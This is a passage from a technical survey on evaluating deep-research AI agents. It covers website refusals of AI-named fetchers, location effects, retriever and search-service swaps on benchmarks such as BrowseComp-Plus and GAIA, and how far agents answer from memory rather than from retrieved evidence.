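In the study, 17.7% to 27.8% of sites refused requests from the campus, depending on which of the eight AI names the request used. The first three rows are the most relevant to deep-research agents, because those tools fetch pages when a user asks for something. The highest refusal rates were for crawlers that collect training data, which many news sites specifically refuse.

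Sites also refuse some names that have nothing to do with AI. The Python tool did about as badly as ChatGPT-User, and so did requests that falsely used the name of Google's crawler. The research bot, whose name was on nobody's list, did much better, so most of these refusals seem to depend on sites recognizing a particular name.

The three columns are not directly comparable. The campus figures cover up to three pages on each of 4,705 sites, and a site counts as refusing if any of those pages is refused. The other two columns cover only the homepages of a sample of 2,000 sites. On sites that every set-up could reach, the refusal rate was three to four percentage points lower from the home connection than from the campus. Both connections are in the same country, so the gap comes from the type of network, not geography.

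The Australian column may understate how much blocking testers who use data centres face. A site that rejects all data-centre traffic would refuse the Chrome requests too, so it would drop out of the count. More blocking by address could therefore lower the figure for blocking by name.

These refusals also persist. When Chen and colleagues repeated the flagged campus requests four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred, so repeated runs of a question will mostly meet the same refusals.

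A tester also can't predict the refusals from a site's published rules. Site owners list the bots they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, but when sites refused user-requested fetchers, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose file didn't exclude those fetchers.

The risk of refusal varies by subject. The fetchers were refused by 11.5% of software and documentation sites, 21.7% of news sites, 26.3% of government sites and 36.9% of travel sites, although the travel group had only 83 sites. A test about flights and hotels is therefore likely to lose many more pages than one about programming. Refusals were less common on less popular sites, ranked between 10,000 and one million, where the refusal rate for the same fetchers was between 7.8% and 10.9%.

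### Who is really asking

The requests in that table used AI companies' names but did not come from them. A site can detect this by comparing the network address with the ranges the company publishes. Chen and colleagues therefore used Anthropic's own fetch tool to request 180 pages that websites had refused to their imitation of it. The real tool received 77% of them. The tool itself rejected another 14% because of robots.txt or an opt-out, and the websites blocked only 2%.

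Claude can read many pages through Anthropic's fetch tool that it can't read through a home-made tool with the same declared name, so the choice of tool could distort a comparison even when the model stays the same. The test covers only one company, and the two tools differed in software as well as address. But it suggests that the 17.7% in the table is far too high for Anthropic's own product, while independent testers who declare an AI name may well face a figure close to it.

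Testers should also record pages that the fetch tool declined to fetch. The agent can't read these pages, just as if the website had blocked it, but they shouldn't be labeled as bot-blocking because the website might have served them.

### Pages altered for AI agents

Sites altered pages much less often than they refused them. Chen and colleagues found that 3.2% to 4.6% of sites altered content for AI names when the requests came from the campus. The unknown bot received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, so at most 1.7 percentage points are specific to AI names. The second and third Chrome requests were useful because pages also change by themselves. A simple text comparison would have flagged 7.2% of sites for treating one Chrome request differently from another.

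Some alterations help the agent. On up to 0.6% of sites, a declared AI visitor received a finished page where the plain browser request got only an empty shell. Other alterations remove or replace text. One major news publisher served a special page with a bank's sponsored copy to every request that used an AI name, but not to ordinary browsers or the imitation of Google's crawler.

To test whether these differences affect answers, Chen and colleagues gave six open-weight models either the agent's version of a page or the browser's version. The models summarized the page and described what the site offered, and another model judged whether the answers would give a user materially different information. For the 38 refused pages, the rate of materially different answers was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than between two ordinary browser visits. For shortened pages, it was 61 to 78 points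 higher.

Those figures are high partly because the models had no other page to consult. A research agent could run another search, and current agents are much stronger than the models tested, which had at most 70 billion parameters. The experiment shows the effect of a refusal when one page is the only source, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in a benchmark.

### What location does to test scores

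Readers usually can't check whether location affected a published result. Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published results on WebVoyager and found no location for eight of them. Of the other three, two were from tests in India and one was from a test in the United States. The six highest scores, from 82% to 90.5%, all had no location. One agent tested in India scored 73.2%, but readers can't tell from the published details how much of the gap between it and the top scores was due to the agent and how much to Indian versions of the websites.

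In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure directly how much location matters, which the audit doesn't do. They ran an agent based on GPT-3.5 from several countries on 104 tasks on live websites, and scored both finished tasks and the share of required milestones the agent reached.

| Location | System | Tasks finished | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Windows, Chrome | 16.5% | 40.2% |
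| United States | Windows, Firefox | 20.2% | 42.1% |
| United States | Linux | 15.4% | 36.5% |
| United Kingdom | Windows | 8.65% | 23.6% |
| Singapore | Windows | 21.2% | 42.3% |

The 4.7-point difference between the United States and Singapore means little, because it amounts to about five of the 104 tasks, and changing the browser within the United States moved the score by nearly as much. The British result is harder to dismiss, because the agent finished nine tasks there, compared with 22 in Singapore, and reached far fewer milestones than anywhere else.

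Pan and colleagues don't establish why. Many of the tasks involve American retailers such as Kohl's and Menards, so British visitors may have been blocked or shown different pages or cookie banners. The grading could also be the cause, because Pan and colleagues checked milestones by the page's address where possible. If a site redirected British visitors to its British address, the agent could have done the right thing without getting credit.

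The experiment is evidence that location can halve an agent's score, but it can't be used to estimate the effect on an agent in 2026. It used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and the agent clicked through websites instead of researching questions. A current agent might close a cookie banner that GPT-3.5 couldn't, but it still couldn't read a page that the server never sends.

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026), a more recent report, describes an agent that came second in a competition on live websites. Of the competition's 100 public practice tasks, 16 used sites that Han couldn't reach from his own network. The report doesn't give the cause, which could have been a country block, a bot block or something else. No agent could have properly completed more than 84 tasks from that network. Counting its best attempt at each task, Han's agent answered about 55 correctly, which is about 55% of all the tasks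 but 65% of those on sites it could reach.

Blocked pages don't always lower the score. An early version of Han's agent hit a captcha and answered from memory. If such an answer is correct, the score doesn't show that the page was blocked.

Akkil and colleagues recommend running WebVoyager from an American network address, and Pan and colleagues also favour American servers. A shared location makes results easier to compare, but the scores then describe the web as seen from the United States, and the agent may work less well for a customer in Britain or Pakistan. Sharing a location also doesn't standardise the type of network or the agent's declared name. In the 2026 measurements, these decided access to far more sites than explicit country blocks did in 2018.

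Few experiments change only the country a deep-research agent runs from. A convincing one would keep the model, tools and declared name fixed, run the same questions from several countries at about the same time, and repeat each run to measure ordinary variation. It would also have to control the search region, the setting that determines which country's results a search service favours. This region can differ from the country the agent runs in, and both affect which pages it finds.

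Readers rarely see which search region an evaluation used. InfoAgent, for example, switches its search region to match the language of the benchmark. This is sensible, because a Chinese question about a local subject is easier to answer with Chinese search results. But comparing its scores in two languages also means comparing two search set-ups, even if the model and the search company are the same.

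## How much of the score depends on the search engine?

Besides region, two search set-ups can differ in provider, ranking method, number of results and snippet length. A search swap measures the effect of these choices by repeating a test with the same model and questions and changing only the search tool or retriever. In published swaps, scores changed by as little as one point and by more than 30.

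### Two ways to find a page

Most of the retrievers in these experiments match either words or meanings. Keyword retrieval looks for documents that contain the words of the query. The standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s and scores a document D for a query Q as

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avg))

The sum runs over the words q in the query. IDF(q) is larger for rarer words, so "Petit" counts for more than "married". f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length, and avg is the average length in the collection. k₁ controls how much repeated mentions add, and b controls how strongly the formula penalizes long documents. BM25 takes little compute and is good at matching exact names, but it can't match "married" with "wed".

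Embedding retrieval matches a query to documents by meaning. A neural network converts the query and every document into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The retriever then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. But a page on a similar subject may rank above the page that contains the exact name in the query.

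### A fixed collection with known evidence

On the live web, a tester can't change the ranking method while keeping everything else the same, because search companies don't publish their methods and the pages keep changing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a fixed collection of documents for BrowseComp's questions, so every agent searches the same pages.

BrowseComp supplies 1,266 questions and answers but no sources. The team gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for web pages supporting every clue. For 124 questions, o3 returned nothing usable. The team dropped another 137 because they couldn't download at least one of the cited pages, either because o3 had invented the address or because the page blocked automated downloads, a problem agents also face.

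Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and the documents that contained the final answer, and looked for replacements where o3's pages didn't give enough support. Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed.

A collection of only helpful pages would be too easy to search, so the team added misleading near-matches. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the team downloaded up to 100 Google results for each search. For the film question, this would have brought in pages about other footballers and other films from 1995. The finished collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 76 near-matches per question.

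### What changing the retriever did

Chen and colleagues ran ten models with BM25 and again with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong embedding retriever. Each search returned the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of five documents.

| Model | BM25 | Embedding retriever | Gain in points | Rank, BM25 → embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 | 1 → 1 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 | 2 → 2 |
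| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 | 3 → 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 | 4 → 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 | 5 (tied) → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 | 5 (tied) → 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 | 7 → 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 | 8 → 4 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 6.5 | 9 → 9 (tied) |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 | 10 → 9 (tied) |

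GPT-5 answered 118 more questions with the better retriever. All ten models improved, and several more than doubled their scores. These are 2025 models, so the size of the gain may differ for current agents.

When the embedding retriever replaced BM25, the top three kept their places, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fourth to eighth and Sonnet 4 rose from eighth to fourth. With 830 questions, sampling error alone would rarely produce either Gemini's 4.7-point lead over Sonnet under BM25 or its 8.1-point deficit with the embedding retriever. Gemini's lead may have come from memory, since without search it answered 7.5% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 1.7%, a 5.8-point gap. Gemini also searched less, about six times per question against Sonnet's nine, so it had fewer chances to benefit from the better retriever.

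Rankings would be less stable if each model used a different search engine. With the same retriever, GPT-5 beats o3 by more than six points. But o3 with the embedding retriever scores 63.5%, well ahead of GPT-5 with BM25. A live comparison in which each model uses its own developer's search service could contain the same kind of reversal, and readers couldn't tell from the scores.

Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with a Google search service, and it scored 59.9%, between its two other results. Google searched the whole live web rather than 100,000 documents that include the evidence, so this result doesn't show that Google ranks pages worse than the embedding retriever does.

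Agents can partly compensate for a poor retriever by writing more queries. With each full question used as a single query, BM25's top five results included 1.2% of the evidence documents, and the embedding retriever's included 14.5%. GPT-5, which wrote about 23 queries per question, found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 and 79.0% with the embedding retriever. GPT-4.1, a weaker searcher, depended more on the retriever; it wrote about ten queries per question and found 16.4% of the evidence with BM25.

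### When the agent already has the evidence

In a gold-evidence run, the tester gives the model the documents that contain the answer, so it doesn't have to search. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly this way, compared with 35.4% using the better retriever and 14.6% using BM25. The annotators checked the questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the documents supported the right answers, so those errors came from GPT-4.1.

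Most of GPT-4.1's failures in the search runs therefore happened because it didn't find the evidence, rather than because it misunderstood it. These failures are only partly due to the retriever, since the agent writes the queries and decides when to stop. The gold-evidence run also leaves out the near-matches, which might have misled the model even if it had found the right pages.

The first version of the paper, from August 2025, includes the same test for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues report that it scored 83.3%, with 50 of the failures due to documents that didn't fit in its context window. Qwen3-32B was about 10 points behind GPT-4.1 when both had the evidence, but 25 points behind when both had to search with the embedding retriever. It averaged less than one search per question, although its instructions told it to use the tool. Someone who saw only the search scores could easily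 conclude that it was much worse at reasoning over documents than it was.

### Settings can matter as much as the retriever

In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) suggest that much of the deficit of BM25, a keyword search method, on BrowseComp-Plus came from its settings and the tools around it, so its low score there may not mean that keyword search is out of date. They first regraded the published GPT-5 runs with a newer judge, which alone raised the BM25 score from 55.9% to 58.3% and the embedding score from 70.1% to 73.0%. They then ran GPT-5 with BM25 in their own agent, Pi-Serini, and it scored 74.6%.

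Hsu and colleagues made several changes, including setting k₁ to 25, when common values are about 1 to 2. In a document of average length, ten mentions of a name count 1.8 times as much as one mention when k₁ is 1, and 7.4 times as much when it is 25. The average document in this collection has more than 5,000 words, so repeated mentions probably help separate a page about someone from a page that names them once in passing. Hsu and colleagues report that tuning improved accuracy by 18.0% over the default settings.

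Pi-Serini also retrieves up to 1,000 documents per search instead of five. It shows the model the first five excerpts and gives it separate tools to look further down the list and to read a document. GPT-5 saw excerpts from 62.7% of the evidence documents in Pi-Serini, hardly more than the 61.7% it found in the original BM25 run, but it answered far more questions correctly, probably because it could read past the first 512 tokens of a document. In BrowseComp-Plus itself, a tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%, and a second model that reordered the top 20 results raised it to 47.1%.

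GPT-5 scored about 58%, 73% or 75% under the same judge depending on the search set-up, even though none of the search tools in these runs was broken. The share of questions an agent can answer "with working tools" therefore depends on the search set-up as well as the model.

The harness may also change which retriever looks better. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared exact text matching with embedding retrieval on 116 questions about long chat histories, a different task from web research. When GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness received search results directly, it scored 93.1% with exact matching and 75.9% with embeddings. When the harness wrote the results to a file for the model to open, the score fell to 55.2% with exact matching and 67.2% with embeddings.

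A retriever designed for agents can produce larger gains than the switch from BM25 to embeddings. *AgentIR* (2026) tested a retriever that uses the agent's reasoning as well as its query. On BrowseComp-Plus, the open research agent Tongyi-DeepResearch scored about 34% with BM25, 49% with a general embedding retriever and 66% with the new one, a range of 32 points with the same model and questions.

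Replacing one retriever with a similar one may barely change the score. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) tried six embedding models in a system that first filters pages by exact conditions, then uses embeddings to rank the rest. Accuracy stayed between 34.6% and 38.0%, perhaps because the filter had already removed most of the irrelevant pages.

### When keyword matching wins

The ranking of retrievers can reverse when the collection changes. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,200 questions about scientific papers and a collection of about 200,000 papers to search. For half of the questions, the agent must identify one paper from a description of its details, figures and relations to other papers. Hu and colleagues tested DR Tulu, an open research agent, on these questions with three retrievers.

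| Retriever | 5 results per search | 10 results per search |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8% | 81.2% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B (embedding) | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| ReasonIR (embedding) | 38.7% | 49.3% |

With five results per search, BM25 led by 29 and 37 points. Doubling the number of results raised gte-Qwen2's score by 16 points, which is more than GPT-5 gained from the better retriever on BrowseComp-Plus. A report that names the retriever but not the number of results therefore omits a setting that can substantially change the score.

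Hu and colleagues give several reasons for the reversal. DR Tulu tends to search with strings of keywords, which work better with BM25 than with retrievers trained on natural sentences. The scientific papers are also about twice as long as the BrowseComp-Plus documents, and their evidence is more spread out. In BrowseComp-Plus, the answer often appears early in the document, which helps embedding retrievers that represent only the start.

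The keyword explanation can't be complete, because Search-R1-32B writes natural sentences and still did far better with BM25 (35.0%) than with gte-Qwen2 (17.5%). The questions may also contribute, since at least some quote the exact titles of related papers, which are ideal for keyword matching. The two studies also had only one embedding model in common, ReasonIR, so they don't compare the same set of retrievers on two collections.

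BM25 had no advantage on the other half of the questions, which ask for background reading on a topic. With ten results per search, gte-Qwen2 scored 33.0% and BM25 30.7% on a measure of how many relevant papers the agent found. No retriever is better for every kind of question, so choosing a particular one would not make scores fair.

### Swapping commercial services

Agents on the live web usually search through a commercial service, which may do more than rank pages. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) ran their agent OpenHands-Versa on GAIA with three such services. It solved 56.96% of the tasks with Brave, 58.18% with Exa and 64.24% with Tavily.

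Soni and colleagues explain the difference in scores by what the agent reads before it opens a page. Brave supplied extracts from the page's text, while Exa and Tavily supplied summaries written by a language model. Tavily also had a language model answer each query using all the results together. The researchers found these answers more accurate than the summaries of single pages, and they consider this one of the main reasons for Tavily's higher score.

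If that is right, part of the Tavily score comes from a second model that did some of the reading. Good summaries also reduce the number of pages the agent has to open, so it may meet fewer captchas and other blocks. But a wrong summary can mislead the agent. In one GAIA task, the agent had to find out who was prime minister, in April 1977, of the first place named in the Book of Esther. It got the place wrong because it relied on an incorrect summary from the search service.

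GAIA's validation set has only 165 tasks, so the scores correspond to 94, 96 and 106 correct answers, and the gap between Brave and Tavily is 12 tasks. If the two runs had used separate random samples of tasks, the 7.3-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10.5 points either way. The true margin may be narrower because both runs used the same tasks, but calculating it would require the result for each task. Each service was also run only once, so it is unclear how much the score would vary between runs with the same service.

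A developer's own search service isn't necessarily the best one for its model. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about recent news, tested models both in a common harness and with their developers' own search products. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 16% higher with its developer's product, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 42% lower. Switching products also changed the prompt, the search budget and probably the search engine, and the companies disclose too little to show which of these changes affected accuracy. Because these figures describe whole products, they are weaker evidence about search engines than the GAIA swap.

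### Services that change or close

Comparisons of live search services also go out of date, and some become impossible to repeat. Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs, which let other companies' programs search Bing, on 11 August 2025. Developers had about three months' notice, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. The closure applied to existing and new customers, although Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* mentions reports that large customers such as DuckDuckGo would be unaffected.

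Microsoft recommended a Bing feature in its Azure service for AI agents instead. This may be an adequate replacement for customers, but a researcher who tested an agent with the old API can't repeat the experiment with it, because it is a different product and may give the model different text. If the new score is lower, the cause could be the model, the web or the search tool.

Smaller changes to a search engine are harder to spot because a company can alter its ranking or snippets without changing the product's name. Two tests that list the same product, such as "Brave" or "Tavily", may therefore have used different versions of it. Saved results or a fixed collection of documents would avoid this problem, but the agent would no longer be tested on the current web.

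### Equal totals, different questions

An agent can get the same score with two search services and still give different answers. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, ran GPT-5.4 separately with Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl on 100 of the 254 questions in SealQA's "Hard" subset. They kept the prompt and the page reader the same and turned off Tavily's written answers. GPT-5.4 answered 25 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl.

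Tavily's advantage in the GAIA comparison does not appear here. This may be because its written answers were turned off, but the model and the questions were also different. The totals do not prove that the services are equally good, because the 95% interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily runs from nine questions in Brave's favour to nine in Tavily's.

The agent got 10 questions right with all three services, but 44 right with at least one. It got 11 questions right with Brave but not Tavily, and another 11 right with Tavily but not Brave, so its totals with the two were the same.

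It is tempting to conclude that each service is good at different questions, and that an agent able to choose the right service would score 44%. But random variation between runs could produce the same pattern. Suppose that the three services are identical, and that GPT-5.4 always answers 8 of the questions correctly, never answers 42 of them, and has a 35% chance on each of the other 50 every time it tries. The expected results are almost the same as the real ones:

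| Correct with | Observed | Expected from identical services |
|---|---|---|
| All three services | 10 | 10.1 |
| Exactly two | 12 | 11.9 |
| Exactly one | 22 | 22.2 |
| None | 56 | 55.7 |

Three runs with one service might have covered just as many questions. The example shows that the overlap can't separate the effect of the service from ordinary variation, but not that the services are identical, since its numbers were chosen to fit. The 44% is also similar to a pass@3 score, and Selvam and Ghosh describe it as a ceiling that depends on hindsight.

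The order of the runs adds another uncertainty. On 17 May 2026, Selvam and Ghosh ran all the Brave questions, then all the Tavily questions, then all the Firecrawl questions, over a little more than two hours. A temporary fault in the model or the page reader during one of those periods would look like a difference between services. Alternating the services question by question would have reduced this risk, and testing each service several times would have shown how much the results vary by chance.

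There is better evidence that the services differ in what they return. For 74 questions, the agent's first query was identical in all three runs. A language model judged whether any search result contained enough to answer the question without the agent opening a page. At least one did for 20 of the 74 with Brave, 10 with Tavily and 7 with Firecrawl. Differences in the agent's wording can't explain this. But Brave's results were also much longer, so its advantage may come from showing more text rather than finding better pages.

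### Wrong answers with the evidence in view

Better search results wouldn't have fixed every error. In the same study, the agent had already retrieved the text of the correct answer in 57 of the wrong answers with Brave, 56 with Tavily and 53 with Firecrawl, about three quarters of the wrong answers for each service.

Those counts overstate how often the agent ignored good evidence, because they come from a simple text match, and almost any page will contain an answer like "5". By the language model's stricter judgment, the search results contained sufficient evidence for 16 of the questions the agent got wrong with Brave, 8 with Tavily and 8 with Firecrawl. The search service may have contributed even to these errors, because it can return misleading text alongside good evidence.

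One question asks how many times Blake Shelton won the television contest *The Voice* as a coach between 2015 and his departure in 2023. The correct answer is five. A Brave snippet listed the five winning seasons, but other snippets gave his total of nine wins across all his seasons. The agent answered nine without opening a page, and it gave the same answer with the other two search services.

The agent also gave correct answers when the judge considered no single search result or page sufficient. This happened at least 8 times with Brave, 9 with Tavily and 15 with Firecrawl. The agent may have combined facts from several documents, which the judge assessed one at a time, or the judge may have missed some evidence. Some answers may also have come from the model's training rather than the search.

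## How often do agents answer from memory instead of from what they find?

A log of an agent's searches shows which pages it received but not whether its answer came from them, because language models learn many facts in training and can use them at any point in a search.

On the earlier film question, an agent might name *La nouvelle tribu* without calling a tool. It might guess the title and then search for it together with the actress's name to check the guess. Or it might retrieve the right list of films and still give a different answer. A tester can catch an answer given without searching by counting tool calls, but has to trace where the query came from to spot a search that only confirms a guess, and has to know which documents contained the answer to spot ignored evidence.

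### Answering without a search

Some products search far more readily than others. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, probably too recent to be in their training data, and let each model choose whether to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on 1% of questions about common knowledge. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the 191 news questions, declined to answer 90, and answered the other 62 without searching. It got 38 of the 39 right when it did search, so the search tool wasn't the problem.

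These habits depend partly on wording. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did noticeably worse on the questions without one. Most of the models were also told to search only for current or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a mistake in the harness.

Skipping the search does no harm if the model already knows the answer, as it may for some benchmark questions. Akkil and colleagues read WebVoyager's 643 tasks and judged that about 15% ask for well-known facts or ones that a simple search would find, such as the men's 100 metres world record. They didn't test whether models could answer these tasks without tools. Passing such a task doesn't show that an agent can navigate a website.

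Current agents search a lot on harder questions. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. The median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33, depending on the agent. If memory raises scores on this benchmark, it mostly does so while the agent is searching.

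### What models can answer with the tools removed

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. It tested six models without tools on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The models' pass@4 scores, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in four attempts, ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. The highest score on BrowseComp was 44.5%, from MiniMax M2.5.

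Models with similar total scores can differ widely in how much they gain from tools. MiniMax M2.5 reached 73.0% on BrowseComp with tools, 28.5 points more than without them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 69.8% with tools, 49.4 points more than its 20.4% without them. A reader who saw only the totals would think the two were about equally good at finding information.

The 44.5% overstates how much MiniMax reliably knows, because pass@4 gives full credit for one correct answer in four attempts. Its average score per attempt could be anywhere from about 11% (44.5 / 4), if it answered each of the questions it got credit for correctly only once, to 44.5%, if it answered them correctly every time.

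The prompt also encouraged guessing, with instructions to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain and to commit to an answer. Some of the differences between models may come from their settings, which weren't identical. For example, DeepSeek answered in one call with its reasoning mode off, while the GLM and Kimi models could reason first.

A correct closed-book answer may not come from memory. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test without tools, GPT-5 mini attempted 101 of the news questions and got 72% right. Random guessing would get 25%, and the news was probably not in its training data. The model may have inferred the likely answer from the question and the options. Guessing is much harder on BrowseComp, which has no answer options, but a model can still infer part of an answer from the clues.

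A closed-book score also doesn't measure how much memory contributed when the model had tools. An agent may research a question that it could have answered from memory, so the score can overstate memory's contribution. It can also understate the contribution when a model remembers only part of what it needs. For example, a model that remembers who scored France's last goal in 1998 but doesn't know the film gets no credit in a closed-book run, but with tools it can skip the first step of the search.

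### When tools add little

If a model does almost as well without tools as with them, it already knows the answers, uses its tools badly, or both. *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (CH-Wang, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) presents the BLUR benchmark, whose results seem to show both. Its 573 questions describe something whose name the writer has forgotten, such as a book with a snowman on the cover. The best agent scored 56%, and the best model without tools, o1, scored 49%. Typing the questions into a search engine and reading the first page of results scored 4%.

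CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that the best agents did only marginally better than the models inside them. But the seven-point gap compares different models, because the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without tools, that model scored 40%, so the agent's tools and harness added 16 points. GPT-4o went from 38% to 50% in another agent. These gains are worthwhile, though they leave the agents far below the 98% that people scored on the same questions. (People's score is flattering, because the team dropped questions on which its own annotators couldn't agree.)

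Tool faults also lowered the agents' scores. For example, when YouTube blocked OpenAI's Operator, the agent sometimes kept retrying the site instead of looking elsewhere. Faulty tools can therefore make the gain from tool use small, even if the model remembers very little.

Some developers try to exclude questions that a model can answer from memory. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun reports removing every question that DeepSeek-R1 could solve without tools from its search training data. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a study of how agents divide up search work, takes a different approach. Without retrieval, DeepSeek answered 36.7% of the test questions and Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%, so the researchers had Qwen3-32B write the final answers. This reduces the influence of memory but doesn't remove it.

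### What happens when the evidence is missing

In an evidence-blocked run, search works normally but the collection no longer contains any document that supports the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* reports such a run on BrowseComp-Plus. The table compares it with closed-book runs, using pass@4 for both.

| Model | Closed-book | Evidence blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
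| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model tested did worse with a search tool that couldn't help than with no tool. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search to confirm what they already believe, and struggle when the results don't confirm it.

The result also limits how often these agents could be answering from memory alone. If they ignored the search results, the two columns would be about the same. Instead, the agents mostly failed to give answers that they could produce without tools. Memory alone therefore accounts for few correct answers in this set-up, and any larger effect of memory must come from how it guides the search.

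The drop has at least three possible causes, one of which is misleading documents. The blocked collection still contained the near-matches that make BrowseComp-Plus hard to search, so it was worse than an ordinary outage, in which an agent gets nothing. In a similar test on easier questions about Wikipedia facts, described in *Search Engines Never Say No*, 65% of the wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage the search had returned.

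The change of prompt may also be a cause. The closed-book prompt asked for a best guess, while the default prompt for the search runs told models to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent following the second prompt might decline to give an answer it couldn't confirm, and would get no credit for declining. *Search Engines Never Say No* reports a large effect from a similar instruction. With the evidence removed, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 41.6% of one set of questions correctly from memory, but only 22.2% when the prompt told it to answer "unknown" if it lacked supporting evidence. Its wrong answers hardly changed, from 52.9% to 50.6%, so the instruction mostly suppressed correct answers.

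The agents may also have kept searching when they should have stopped. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents two-step questions and a search tool that returned paragraphs belonging to other questions. The agents labelled 97% to 100% of these results useless, but most of them kept searching until they had used up their eight actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions. When the harness made it answer at that point, it was right on 114 of them (40%), but when left to itself it answered only one.

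In the *LiveBrowseComp* runs, the harness prompted agents for a final answer when they reached their turn limit, so they couldn't fail just by running out of turns. But it instructed them to answer from the information they had gathered, which did little to encourage answers from memory.

The collapse doesn't happen with every model or every kind of question. With the evidence removed, Opus 5.5 still answered about 41% of the easier questions correctly and Sonnet 5.5 answered between 28% and 35%, while two small Qwen models managed 3% to 6%. A strong model can therefore still get many questions right when retrieval fails completely, as long as the facts are well known. These runs had no closed-book comparison, so they can't show whether the search tool made the models worse.

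### Where queries come from, and which evidence agents use

*LiveBrowseComp* examines how memory guides a search by tracing each query to where its key information first appeared. A query is model-originated if the information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a retrieved document. For example, a search for Emmanuel Petit's wife is model-originated if the model remembered that Petit scored the goal, and retrieval-originated if it got his name from a page about the match. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

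The share of searches that only confirmed guesses could be lower than half, because a model that works out a new lead from what it has read also writes that lead in its reasoning before searching for it. The increase in later rounds may simply reflect harder questions, since a run that is still going has usually failed to find a good lead in the documents.

*LiveBrowseComp* also measures how often agents use the evidence they retrieve. A supporting document counts as used if its evidence appears in the model's reasoning or final answer within three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1.

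GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly in Liu and Zhu's runs, which used the same retriever, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents ignore two thirds of their evidence. Repetition may explain part of it, because 20% to 29% of searches in those runs returned only evidence that the agent already had, and an agent has little reason to mention the same document twice.

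Wrong answers are a better place to look for ignored evidence. In Liu and Zhu's study, five of the six agents had retrieved at least one document that the benchmark marks as sufficient for the answer in 36% to 48% of their failures, and Kimi K2.6 had done so in 52%. Not all of these were reasoning failures. Some runs ended without an answer, and about a fifth of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers were so similar in wording to the reference answer that the grader may have been too strict.

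Liu and Zhu also tested whether success depends on finding the evidence. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question and others didn't. On these questions, agents were right 73.8% of the time when they retrieved such a document and 2.2% of the time when they didn't.

*DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) treats this dependence as complete, and writes accuracy as the chance of retrieving the evidence times the chance of then using it. With R for "the agent retrieved the evidence", the full formula has a second term:

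P(correct) = P(R) × P(correct | R) + P(not R) × P(correct | not R)

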